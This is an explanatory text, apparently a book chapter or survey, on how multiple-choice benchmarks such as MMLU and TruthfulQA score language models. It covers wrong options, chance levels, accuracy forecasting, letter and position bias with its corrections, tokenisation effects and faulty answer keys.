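Wrong options affect the score even when their style doesn't reveal that they are wrong. An item counts as correct only if the right option scores higher than all the others, so the same model can pass an item with one set of wrong options and fail it with another. Suppose a cloze-format item asks which planet has the most moons, and a model gives "Saturn", the right answer, a probability of 0.02, and "Neptune" and "Mars" 0.01 each. The item counts as correct, but it would count as wrong if the options also included "Jupiter", to which the model gives 0.03.

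In the cloze format, an extra wrong option can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass, because the model scores each option separately. When the prompt lists the options, adding a wrong one can also raise the score. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tests models that read the whole list at once and finds that adding options makes them favor the right option more over a given wrong one.

### The number of options and the chance level

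A guesser who picks at random from k options is right 1/k of the time. This chance level is 50 per cent with two options, 25 with four and 10 with ten, so an accuracy of 50 per cent can mean nothing or a good deal. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark of intuition about training neural networks, offers a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a model is certain of the answer to a fraction a of the questions and guesses on the rest:

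accuracy ≈ a + (1 − a)/k

A model that knows half the answers would score 75 per cent with two options, 62.5 with four and 55 with ten. Solving for a gives the usual correction for guessing:

a = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The correction can change a comparison. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested both benchmarks with the kind of options-only classifier they used on GoldenSwag. It scored about the same on both, 39 per cent on MMLU and 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, but the corrected scores are 19 and 34 per cent. The extra options made a random guess less likely to be right, but they also made the right answer easier to identify from the options alone.

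*ArchitectureIQ* rebuilt its questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 options, and the formula fitted the results of all four models well (R² of at least 0.94). However, the fit also includes the one-option case, which every model gets right. The assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly is also crude, because a model can sometimes rule out only some of the wrong options, as in the moons example, where it can reject Mars but not Jupiter.

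*Rigel-Ladon* fits a different curve to accuracies measured with 2 to 35 options. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer falls in a straight line as log(k − 1) rises. Pure guessing would give a slope of −1, and the measured slopes lie between −0.68 and −0.88. The two formulas make very different predictions for a model that scores 90 per cent with two options:

| Options | *ArchitectureIQ* formula | *Rigel-Ladon* formula, slope −0.8 |
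|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 61% |
| 35 | 81% | 35% |

Under the first formula, accuracy never falls below the share of answers the model knows. Under the second, accuracy keeps falling as options are added, because each one is another chance for the model to choose wrongly. The two studies used different tasks, so each formula may be right for the tasks it was fitted to. The correction for guessing is fine as a rough adjustment, but it is a poor guide to how a model would score with more options.

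### Random, related and near-identical options

The content of the wrong options matters as much as their number. If a question asks when the *Titanic* sank, rejecting "a violin" requires knowing only that the answer is a date. Rejecting 1815 requires a rough idea of the period, and rejecting 1913 requires knowing the exact year. An accuracy of 90 per cent would therefore indicate a different level of knowledge with each kind of wrong option.

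Near-identical wrong options also have the advantage of usually matching the right one in length and in most of their words, so the effects of these features on likelihood largely cancel, as they do in BLiMP's sentence pairs.

*MASTERMINDEVAL* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2025) uses the board game Mastermind to test how the closeness of the wrong options to the right one affects the score. In the game, a player has to find a hidden code of coloured symbols. After each guess, the player learns how many symbols are in the right place and how many belong to the code but are in the wrong place. A standard algorithm played more than 30,000 games until only one code fitted the feedback. The prompt shows the guesses and feedback from a game, and the tester ranks several codes by log-likelihood. The wrong codes are random in one version of the test and each differ from the right code by a single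 symbol in the other.

The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models in the study, which have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The last column shows how many of the possible wrong codes are one symbol away from the right one.

| Game | Random wrong codes | Close wrong codes | Wrong codes one symbol away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 places, 4 symbols | 30.5% | 33.8% | 6 of 15 |
| 3 places, 5 symbols | 44.9% | 44.9% | 12 of 124 |
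| 4 places, 6 symbols | 62.4% | 55.0% | 20 of 1,295 |

In Golde and colleagues' results, random codes were consistently easier to reject only when the codes were longest, although the paper states the finding without that limit. All eight models did better against random codes of that length, by 3 to 13 points, but none did with the shortest codes.

The last column explains much of this. In the smallest game, 40 per cent of all wrong codes are one symbol away from the right one, so a randomly chosen wrong code is often a close one. In the largest game, fewer than 2 per cent are that close. Readers who are told only that the wrong options are "random" therefore learn little about how difficult they are, unless they also know what the options were drawn from.

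Oddly, the models got better at ranking the right code above random ones as the game got harder, even though they got worse at writing the code themselves. Phi-4's ranking accuracy rose from 44 per cent with two places to 50 with three and 67 with four, while its success rate in writing the code fell from 50 per cent to 12 and then 3. Golde and colleagues suggest that the models eliminate options using statistical regularities from their training. For example, the right code has to fit the feedback, so it may resemble the earlier guesses more than a random code does, and language models tend to favour text that repeats what came before. Whatever the cause, Phi-4's 67 per cent accuracy against random codes does not show that it can deduce the answer.

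### From the right answer's probability to accuracy

The dependence on wrong options also makes accuracy hard to forecast. Developers want to train a few small models and use the results to predict how a much larger one will do. This works well for the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, which follows formulas called scaling laws. Accuracy on particular benchmarks has been far less predictable.

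Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which the predictability gets lost. They scored five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks with the default settings of EleutherAI's harness. For every item, they measured how closely a model's score tracked the computation spent on training it, which they estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They repeated this for each quantity on the way from log-likelihood to accuracy:

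1. The log-likelihood of the right option. On the harder part of ARC, it had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90 per cent of items.
2. The probability of the right option. Taking the exponential does not change which model scores higher, so rank correlations stay exactly the same.
3. The right option's share of the probability on all the listed options. The proportion of items with a correlation above 0.75 dropped to 40 per cent.
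4. Accuracy, which is 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. The correlations dropped again.

The third step, the first to involve the wrong options, divides each option's probability by the total for the list. In Ding's (2026) example from *JET*, a system that makes decisions by likelihood ranking, probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 become shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

An example with invented probabilities shows how this can break the relationship between score and scale. The other options are too improbable to affect the result.

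| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Right option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 67% | Correct |
| Medium | 0.005 | 0.008 | 38% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% | Correct |

The right option's probability rises steadily, by a factor of 20 in all. The medium model still fails the item because the wrong option's probability rises faster for a while, which a reader couldn't tell from the right option's column alone.

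The right option's probability alone often doesn't determine whether the model is scored as correct. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a question with four options where the right one has a probability of 0.4. The model is correct if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 0.6. An option is certain to win if it has more than half of the total probability of the listed options, and with four options, it is certain to lose if it has less than a quarter.

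In the real data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as training computation grew. This makes sense, since a model that learns what kind of answer a question calls for will give more probability to every answer of that kind. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones still varied by several orders of magnitude.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because the effect of a shift depends on which option gains the probability. Moving 0.01 from one very unlikely option to another changes nothing, while moving it to a close rival of the correct answer can turn a right answer into a wrong one. They conclude that forecasting accuracy requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each item, and they leave open whether anyone can do this.

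They also tested the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the options' shares and the ideal result of 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. This score changes smoothly instead of jumping between 0 and 1, so it should have been easier to predict if the jump were the main problem. But its correlations with computation were hardly different from those of the shares, so the smoothness did not restore the correlation lost when the wrong options were included.

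The pattern held across most benchmarks and model families, and the drop at the third step is convincing. The further drop at the fourth is harder to interpret, because an item that every model gets right has constant accuracy, which cannot correlate with anything even though the result is perfectly predictable. Correlations on single items also don't directly measure the error in a forecast for the whole benchmark.

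### Later attempts to forecast accuracy

A common way to forecast a large model's accuracy on a task is to predict its loss on that task and then convert the loss into an accuracy (*Signal and Noise*, 2025). If the loss covers only the right answers, the conversion leaves out the likelihoods of the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues found also affect accuracy. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task performance depends on training loss. They found that a straight line, after a suitable transformation, fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

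Forecasts have improved since 2024. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of using a fixed formula, to extend a model's accuracy curve from its earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives small models hints of varying strength and fits accuracy to hint strength and model size. This produces usable forecasts even for benchmarks on which the small models score near zero without hints. Neither method requires a separate forecast for each wrong option, so the obstacle is smaller than it seemed in 2024.

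Even when accuracy is predictable, it can follow a different trend from the probability of the right answer. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) studies how the benefit of looking up documents depends on a model's size and training. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, its formulas predicted the error rate about as well as they predicted the right answer's probability (average errors of 6.30 and 6.29 per cent), although the paper left out benchmarks where the error rate gave no stable fit. Larger and more heavily trained models gained more from the documents when the gain was measured by error rate, but on five of the six benchmarks they gained less when it was measured by the right answer's probability.

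The study also fitted the Brier score, whose trends went in the same direction as the error rate's on five of the six benchmarks. So most of the reversal appears as soon as the measure includes the wrong options, which is also the step where Schaeffer and colleagues saw the correlations fall. Someone asking whether large models benefit from looking things up would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they used the error rate or a measure that leaves out the wrong options.

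### TruthfulQA: scoring a set of answers

Wrong answers are central to *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. A model trained to imitate human text may learn these misconceptions. In the main version of the test, the model writes an answer and people judge it. Two other measures use the likelihoods the model assigns to a set of true and a set of false reference answers for each question.

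- MC1 is an ordinary likelihood ranking of one true answer against usually four or five false ones.
- MC2 uses all the reference answers and gives partial credit. It is the share of the listed probability that falls on true answers:

MC2 = (sum of P(a | x) over the true answers) / (sum of P(a | x) over all the answers)

TruthfulQA's MC2 score is the average over all questions. Papers and leaderboards often report a single TruthfulQA score without naming the measure. In paopao0226's forum thread *what kind of task does TruthfulQA eval*, another user had to compare the Open LLM Leaderboard's figures with published results for two Llama models to work out that the leaderboard used MC2.

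Adding up the likelihoods of several answers only partly remedies surface form competition, because the model gets credit for a true answer only in the wordings that somebody listed. For the question "Where is Walt Disney's body?", Lin and colleagues list several true answers of different precision, including that it was cremated and that it was interred in Glendale, California. For the false answers, they searched the internet for misconceptions and conspiracy theories and found claims that the body is frozen, in suspended animation or buried under Disneyland.

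With invented probabilities, the choice of answers changes the score like this:

| Answers on the list | MC2 |
|---|---|
| cremated (true, 0.004), frozen (false, 0.006) | 40% |
| the same, plus Glendale (true, 0.002) | 50% |
| the first two, plus suspended animation (false, 0.005) | 27% |
| all four | 35% |

The model is the same in every row. With "cremated" as the single true answer, the model would fail MC1 every time, because "frozen" is more probable. Its MC2 score varies between 27 and 50 per cent, depending on how many theories the search found and how many ways of stating the truth the question writer thought of. Ding makes the same point about relative probabilities in general, noting that even listing an answer twice changes them.

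MC2's chance level also varies between questions. A model that gives every reference answer the same probability scores the proportion of true answers on the list, which is 37.5 per cent with three true and five false answers and 50 per cent with four of each. Because the formula doesn't adjust likelihoods for answer length, a short answer can outweigh several long ones.

No model tested in 2021 did significantly better than guessing on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. This fits the account of Schaeffer and colleagues, because Lin and colleagues had looked for false answers that become more probable as a model gets better at imitating people. When they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models wrote more true answers than smaller ones, so the form of the questions did not explain the larger models'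 worse results.

The trend did not last. Lin and colleagues extended a straight line through the scores of three InstructGPT models, early versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and found that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48 per cent. They correctly expected faster progress in practice.

### The binary version

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) published a replacement for MC1 in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Testers had begun to show models all the answers at once and ask them to choose one, but the reference answers were not written for that, and many are paraphrases of one another. For example, one item asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about and offers both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana". These mean the same thing, so if only one option is right, it can't be either of them. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA*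 that simple rules of this kind could score 79.6 per cent without the question.

This trick doesn't work on MC1 as first defined, because MC1 uses the cloze format. Paraphrases can instead lower the score there, since each additional wording of a false answer is another chance for it to score higher than the true one.

The new version gives one true and one false answer per question. Evans and colleagues chose the false answer to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true one in format and length. Models' scores on the two versions were highly correlated, and nearly all models did better on the new one. Evans and colleagues argue that capable models should have done better on the old version if models had been using the extra options to find the answer, so past results are probably valid.

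The second part of this argument does not account for the rise in the chance level from roughly 20 to 50 per cent. By the formula in *ArchitectureIQ*, a model that knows half the answers scores 60 per cent with five options and 75 with two. If tricks with the extra options raised its five-option score to 65, the model would still score higher with two options, so comparing the scores would not reveal the tricks. The high correlation is better evidence, but it would also appear if all the models gained about equally from the tricks.

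Chandak and colleagues found that the true answer in the new pairs can often be identified without seeing the question. They trained a classifier on only the answer options from half of the items, and it picked the true answer in 83 per cent of the other half. They note that having only two options may even make it easier to tell true answers from false ones by their form. A model without such training may not use these cues, but its score on the binary version is hard to interpret as truthfulness unless it is well above 83 per cent.

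## Scoring letters instead of answers: MMLU

Answer length, word frequency and competing wordings distort a likelihood ranking because the scored texts differ. Scoring only the labels A to D avoids much of this distortion. The best-known benchmark that uses this letter format is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding).

### The questions and the prompt

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice tests for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing would average 25 per cent. Online workers without special training scored 34.5 per cent, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate, partly by guesswork, that experts would average 89.8 per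 cent.

The prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved questions from it, and ends with the test question and the word "Answer:". In 2020, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9 per cent with five solved questions, while the three smaller versions scored about 25 per cent.

In the letter format, the tester scores the same four letters for every question, and one run of the model gives the likelihoods of all four. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) illustrates the advantage with a question about which quotation comes from *Macbeth*. When the tester scores the quotations themselves, as in the cloze format, the right line may score lower than a wrong one because Shakespeare's English is improbable. Scoring only the letters avoids this problem.

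Researchers measured the benefit of scoring letters by corrupting the text of the answer options in three benchmarks, either randomly changing the case of characters or inserting stray spaces. They tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on computer code. In the cloze format, its accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with random capitals and 10.3 with extra spaces, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 points in the letter format.

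*PalmX 2025* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025), a contest on Arabic and Islamic culture, scores only the labels so that the length of the answers cannot bias the result. This protects only the scoring step, because the model still reads the options in the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened options, models chose them more often in this format too.

### Linking an answer to its letter

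The letter format also requires the model to match its chosen option to a letter, an ability that Robinson and colleagues call symbol binding. In one of their examples, GPT-3 chose A when the options were "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans". It chose A again when they reversed the list, so its answer changed from pizza to French beans.

Their test of this ability presents each question with its options in every possible order, which gives 24 orders for four options. The score is the share of orders in which the model chooses its most frequent answer. A model that always chooses the same answer, whatever its letter, scores 100 per cent, even if that answer is wrong. A model that always picks A scores 25 per cent, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. Random choices would score about 35 per cent, since one option would be chosen more often by luck.

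On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 scored close to 25 per cent for consistency. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model scored far higher, and GPT-3, from which both derive, scored about half as high as they did. Accuracy followed the same pattern. The table compares the letter format with the best of three cloze scores (the plain sum, division by tokens and PMI), all with five solved examples.

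| Benchmark | GPT-3, cloze | GPT-3, letters | Codex, cloze | Codex, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4% | 41.4% | 65.6% | 83.0% |
| StoryCloze | 76.4% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 97.4% |
| RACE, middle-school part | 57.2% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 89.2% |

On MMLU without solved examples, Codex scored 49.5 per cent in the cloze format and 62.1 per cent with letters. On OpenBookQA, however, GPT-3 scored 16 points lower with letters than in the cloze format. A low letter score can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it cannot link an answer to its letter.

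Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found signs that models choose an answer and link it to its letter in separate steps. They trained probes to detect the winning option at different points in the prompt. Right after the last option, a probe could already identify the winner's position in the list. When they reassigned the letters at random but kept the order of the options, this probe still found the right position but not the right letter. Probes could read the letter only around the word "Answer:", in the later layers. The study used two fairly small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, on easy questions, so larger models may work differently.

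### Three MMLU scores for the same model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA 65B, then the top model, was far below the figure in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, explained why in its post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* Three programs for running MMLU were in use: the original from the benchmark's creators, one from Stanford's HELM benchmark collection, and one in EleutherAI's harness. Meta had adapted the original, while the leaderboard used the harness.

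All three gave the model five solved questions and four lettered options, but the prompts and scoring rules differed. For a question about foreign policy, they looked like this:

| | Original | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about us foreign policy. | As in the original | None |
| Question | How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation? | The same, after "Question:" | The same, after "Question:" |
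| Options | A. It damaged support for … (and so on to D) | As in the original | The same, after "Choices:" |
| Last line | Answer: | Answer: | Answer: |
| Scoring rule | The right letter must be more probable than the other three | The right letter must be the most probable of all tokens | The right letter and its full text must be more probable than the other three |

HELM's rule is the strictest because it counts an item as wrong whenever the most probable next token is a word such as "Zygote", even if the right letter is more probable than the other three. The harness added up the log-probabilities of the letter and the option text after it. This hybrid format let the length and wording of the options affect the score again.

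Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

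With the harness, LLaMA 65B scored almost 15 points lower and Falcon 40B ranked first. The three weakest models scored 7 to 10 points higher. With letters alone, these models did hardly better than guessing, probably because they could not link answers to letters, and the full text gave them another way to score. The post does not test the prompts and the scoring rules separately, but the small differences between HELM and the original suggest that prompt details matter less than the scoring rules. They also suggest that, after five examples, the models nearly always gave one of the four letters the highest probability.

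Contributors to the harness rewrote its MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began rescoring the whole leaderboard. In June 2024 the leaderboard moved to a new set of benchmarks, with MMLU-Pro in place of MMLU. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives two reasons: models had reached the human baseline on the old benchmarks, and some newer models showed signs of contamination, meaning test questions had got into their training data.

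Published scores continued to differ. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, had models write the letter of their answer, because many companies no longer provided token probabilities. Using nearly the same prompt for every model, they got scores that differed by up to 5 points from those the developers had reported. GPT-4 scored 82.4 per cent instead of 86.4, and Claude 2.1 scored 73.5 instead of 78.5.

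### Preference for a letter or for a position

Even when everyone uses the same program, the score depends on which letters the right answers have. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original order | All answers A | All B | All C | All D |
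|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA 30B is 14 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo with the answer options in their original order, but 3 points ahead when the correct answer is always A. It gains because it favours A. On 1,000 questions where each letter was correct equally often, it picked A 34.6 per cent of the time and D 15.8 per cent.

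A model that picks A too often may favour the letter or the first place in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. In another test, they removed the labels and had the model choose by the text of the options. They measured bias as the standard deviation of four accuracies, one each for questions with the answer A, B, C and D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels, so most of the bias came from the letters.

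However, removing the labels also changed how the study obtained answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out its chosen option, and for the open models the study switched to length-normalised likelihoods. Some models, including LLaMA 30B, were still clearly biased towards certain positions, and the bias of Llama 2 70B on MMLU grew slightly. Warning GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order did not help, and asking it to reason step by step helped only a little.

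### How PriDe removes the bias

One way to cancel both preferences is to run each question with its options in several orders and average the probabilities for each option. Four orders are enough to put every option beside every letter once, but they take four times the computation. Zheng and colleagues' cheaper method, PriDe, assumes that a letter's probability is proportional to the product of two factors:

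P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × P(option beside the letter)

The prior is the model's preference for that letter and its usual place, and the second factor is the probability the option would get without this preference. The method has four steps:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, for example 5 per cent, and run each one in the four orders.
2. For each letter, average its log-probability over the four orders. Each letter has now stood beside all four options, so the options add the same amount to every average, and any remaining difference comes from the prior.
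3. Convert the averages into probabilities that add up to 1, and average these over the sample.
4. Run every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and take the letter with the highest result.

With invented numbers, the last step might look like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on this question | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
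| Probability divided by prior | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.75 | 0.67 |

Dividing by the prior changes the model's answer from A to C, because A is no more probable here than on any other question. This resembles the PMI correction, but PriDe estimates the prior from real questions instead of a neutral prompt.

PriDe needs no answer key, and with a 5 per cent sample it takes about 1.15 runs per question. Across 20 models, it reduced the bias more than reordering did for the same small amount of computation, and it usually raised accuracy. It mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence. Priors from one group of subjects also worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

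### Never A

In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured models' preferences for answer letters by asking for the best of four options that all consisted of the word "choice". They averaged the results over all 24 orders of the labels to cancel out the effect of position, and found that every model preferred A. For GPT-2, Mistral and SOLAR, but not for two Llama models, these preferences almost perfectly matched the differences in MMLU accuracy between questions with different correct letters.

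GPT-2 picked A on nearly every MMLU question and still scored 23.1 per cent, the average share of questions whose answer is A. Moore and colleagues made four versions of the benchmark to expose such cases, each with a different letter that is never the right answer. A model's score is its lowest accuracy across the four versions.

| Model | MMLU | Never A | Never B | Never C | Never D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
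| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

Mistral's score drops from 39.3 to 27.3 per cent, barely above guessing. The lower score is a useful warning but a harsh measure of knowledge, because it counts only the version in which the model's preference lowers its score the most. The study also used only small models and no solved examples, so it is weak evidence about the usual test with five examples.

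Moore and colleagues tried scoring the same word for every option. They put one letter at a time into the prompt and compared how probable the word "best" was after each. All the models still favoured some letters over others, and SOLAR's accuracy on MMLU fell from 56.4 to 36.6 per cent.

### Copying the letters of the examples

Solved examples can reduce a model's preference for a letter, but they can also create a new one. Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA 30B avoided C without examples and favoured it when given five. In *ABCD* (ICML 2026), Nowak, Cadet and Chin tested whether models copy the pattern of the examples. Their test set, NonsenseQA, contains 1,000 questions made of random words. Each has four random options, one arbitrarily marked correct, so understanding cannot raise a score above 25 per cent.

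When the correct letter was the same in all five examples and in the test question, several of the 13 models scored above 95 per cent. GPT-OSS referred to the examples in its written reasoning, while Qwen3 8B followed the pattern without mentioning it. The questions were meaningless, so copying was the best strategy, and this result doesn't show how often a model would copy when it knows the answer.

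To remedy this, Nowak and colleagues replace the letters with identical dashes and have the model write out its choice. A second model then finds the option closest in meaning. On NonsenseQA, several models dropped to near 25 per cent, while others stayed around 50. Across five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy from moving the right answer fell to about a third of its previous level. But on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the average ratio of new to old variance was 0.99, so the method made almost no difference. It also no longer ranks the options by likelihood.

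### RBCorr and whether a correction can be reused

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, keep the letters and their probabilities. They average each letter's log-probability over 100 questions whose correct answers are split evenly among A, B, C and D, then subtract this average from the letter's score on each remaining question. The model runs only once on each question, but unlike with PriDe, the tester must know the answers to the 100 questions to balance them.

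The correction hardly changed accuracy on MMLU. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two solved examples in the prompt, accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.2 points in the four subject groups, although the model's choices became clearly more evenly spread across the letters in two of them. The same correction raised accuracy on bAbI, a set of yes/no questions, from 59.0 to 87.9 per cent. Letter preference therefore seems to lower this model's MMLU accuracy only slightly when the prompt includes examples.

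Bhatt and Ivanova also doubt that testers can reuse a correction. They call a transfer successful if it keeps at least 80 per cent of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22 per cent of transfers between datasets met this standard, and only 10 per cent of transfers between models or between prompts did. The standard is hard to apply to MMLU, where there is almost no gain in accuracy to keep, so the result does not flatly contradict PriDe's success across subjects. But corrections from another model or prompt made the bias slightly worse on average, so there is good reason to estimate a new correction for each model and prompt.

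### The space before the letter

In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35, while "D" with a space before it is token 423. A tester can end the prompt with "Answer:" and score the token with the space, or end it with "Answer:" and a space and score the bare letter. The bare letter is the same token as the label in the list of options, but after a colon the tokeniser normally produces the token with the space. Researchers use both methods.

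Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two on 15 models. On MMLU without solved examples, the joined token raised every model's score, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy. The tester groups questions by the probability of the chosen letter and compares each group's average probability with its share of right answers. If the average is 80 per cent and the model gets 70 per cent right, the gap is 10 points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

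| Model | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, joined | Calibration error, bare letter | Calibration error, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 82.3% | 82.6% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Scoring the joined token instead of the bare letter moves Qwen ahead of the Llama model to first place among the 15 models. On HellaSwag, the joined token raised Qwen's accuracy by more than 11 points. On MMLU, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 1.9 points with five solved examples and by 0.5 points when the model reasoned before answering.

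The likely reason is that a separate space token rarely comes before a letter in ordinary text. Both methods gave the same score with the labels 1 to 4, which fits this explanation because the tokeniser always separates a digit from the space before it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend scoring the joined token and comparing models only on results obtained that way. Bhatt and Ivanova avoid the choice by adding the probabilities of both tokens.

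### Faulty questions and wrong keys

No adjustment to the letters helps when the question is faulty or the answer key is wrong. For Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. The study estimates that 6.49 per cent of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology the figure was 57 per cent, and about three in ten virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. In logical fallacies and college chemistry, more than a fifth of the questions were faulty. The faults include the following:

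| Fault | Example or likely cause |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include |
| Garbled options | In college chemistry, part of the question became option A and option D disappeared |
| No right answer | The right option may have dropped out when someone cut a list from five options to four |
| Several right answers | A logic question accepts one formula and rejects an equivalent one |
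| Wrong key | The source gives B as the answer, but MMLU has C |

When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point, and a weaker model may gain it by mistake. A model with perfect knowledge would score about 93.5 per cent if it got no credit for any faulty question. Gaps of a point or two between strong models are much smaller than the share of faulty questions.

Llama 3.1 405B scored 93 per cent on the sound virology questions and 57 per cent on the full set. The study reports that the model's rank rose from 16th to first, but the old rank was among HELM's much longer list of models and the new one was among ten. Removing faulty questions cannot explain every change in the scores. GPT-4 fell from 91 to 43 per cent on human sexuality, which would be possible only if more than 80 per cent of the questions were faulty. GPT-4's two scores probably come from different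 test set-ups.

In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have seen the questions in training and memorised the answer key, including its errors.

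## When the top-ranked option is not what the model writes

The fourth assumption behind a likelihood ranking is that the top-ranked option agrees with what the model would write. Even with a perfect answer key and a model that has no favourite letter, an MMLU score would still depend on this assumption, because it would come from comparing a few listed texts, while users read whatever the model writes.

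The top-ranked option can differ from what the model writes even in the ice cube example. The ice cube ranked above the clay brick because its whole text was more probable, but "a" was a more probable first token than "an". A model that always writes its most probable next token would therefore not write "an ice cube".

### Where the rest of the probability goes

An instruction-tuned model may open with a phrase such as "Sure", refuse, reason before answering, or give an answer that isn't on the list. In all these cases, the scored options have only a small share of the probability. Suppose a tester asks the question about the sun in the letter format, with A for the ice cube and B for the clay brick. The numbers in this example are invented.

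| First word of the reply | Probability | Reply then settles on A | Reply then settles on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.06 | 0% | 100% |
| The (as in "The answer is") | 0.55 | 90% | 10% |
| Sure | 0.30 | 85% | 15% |
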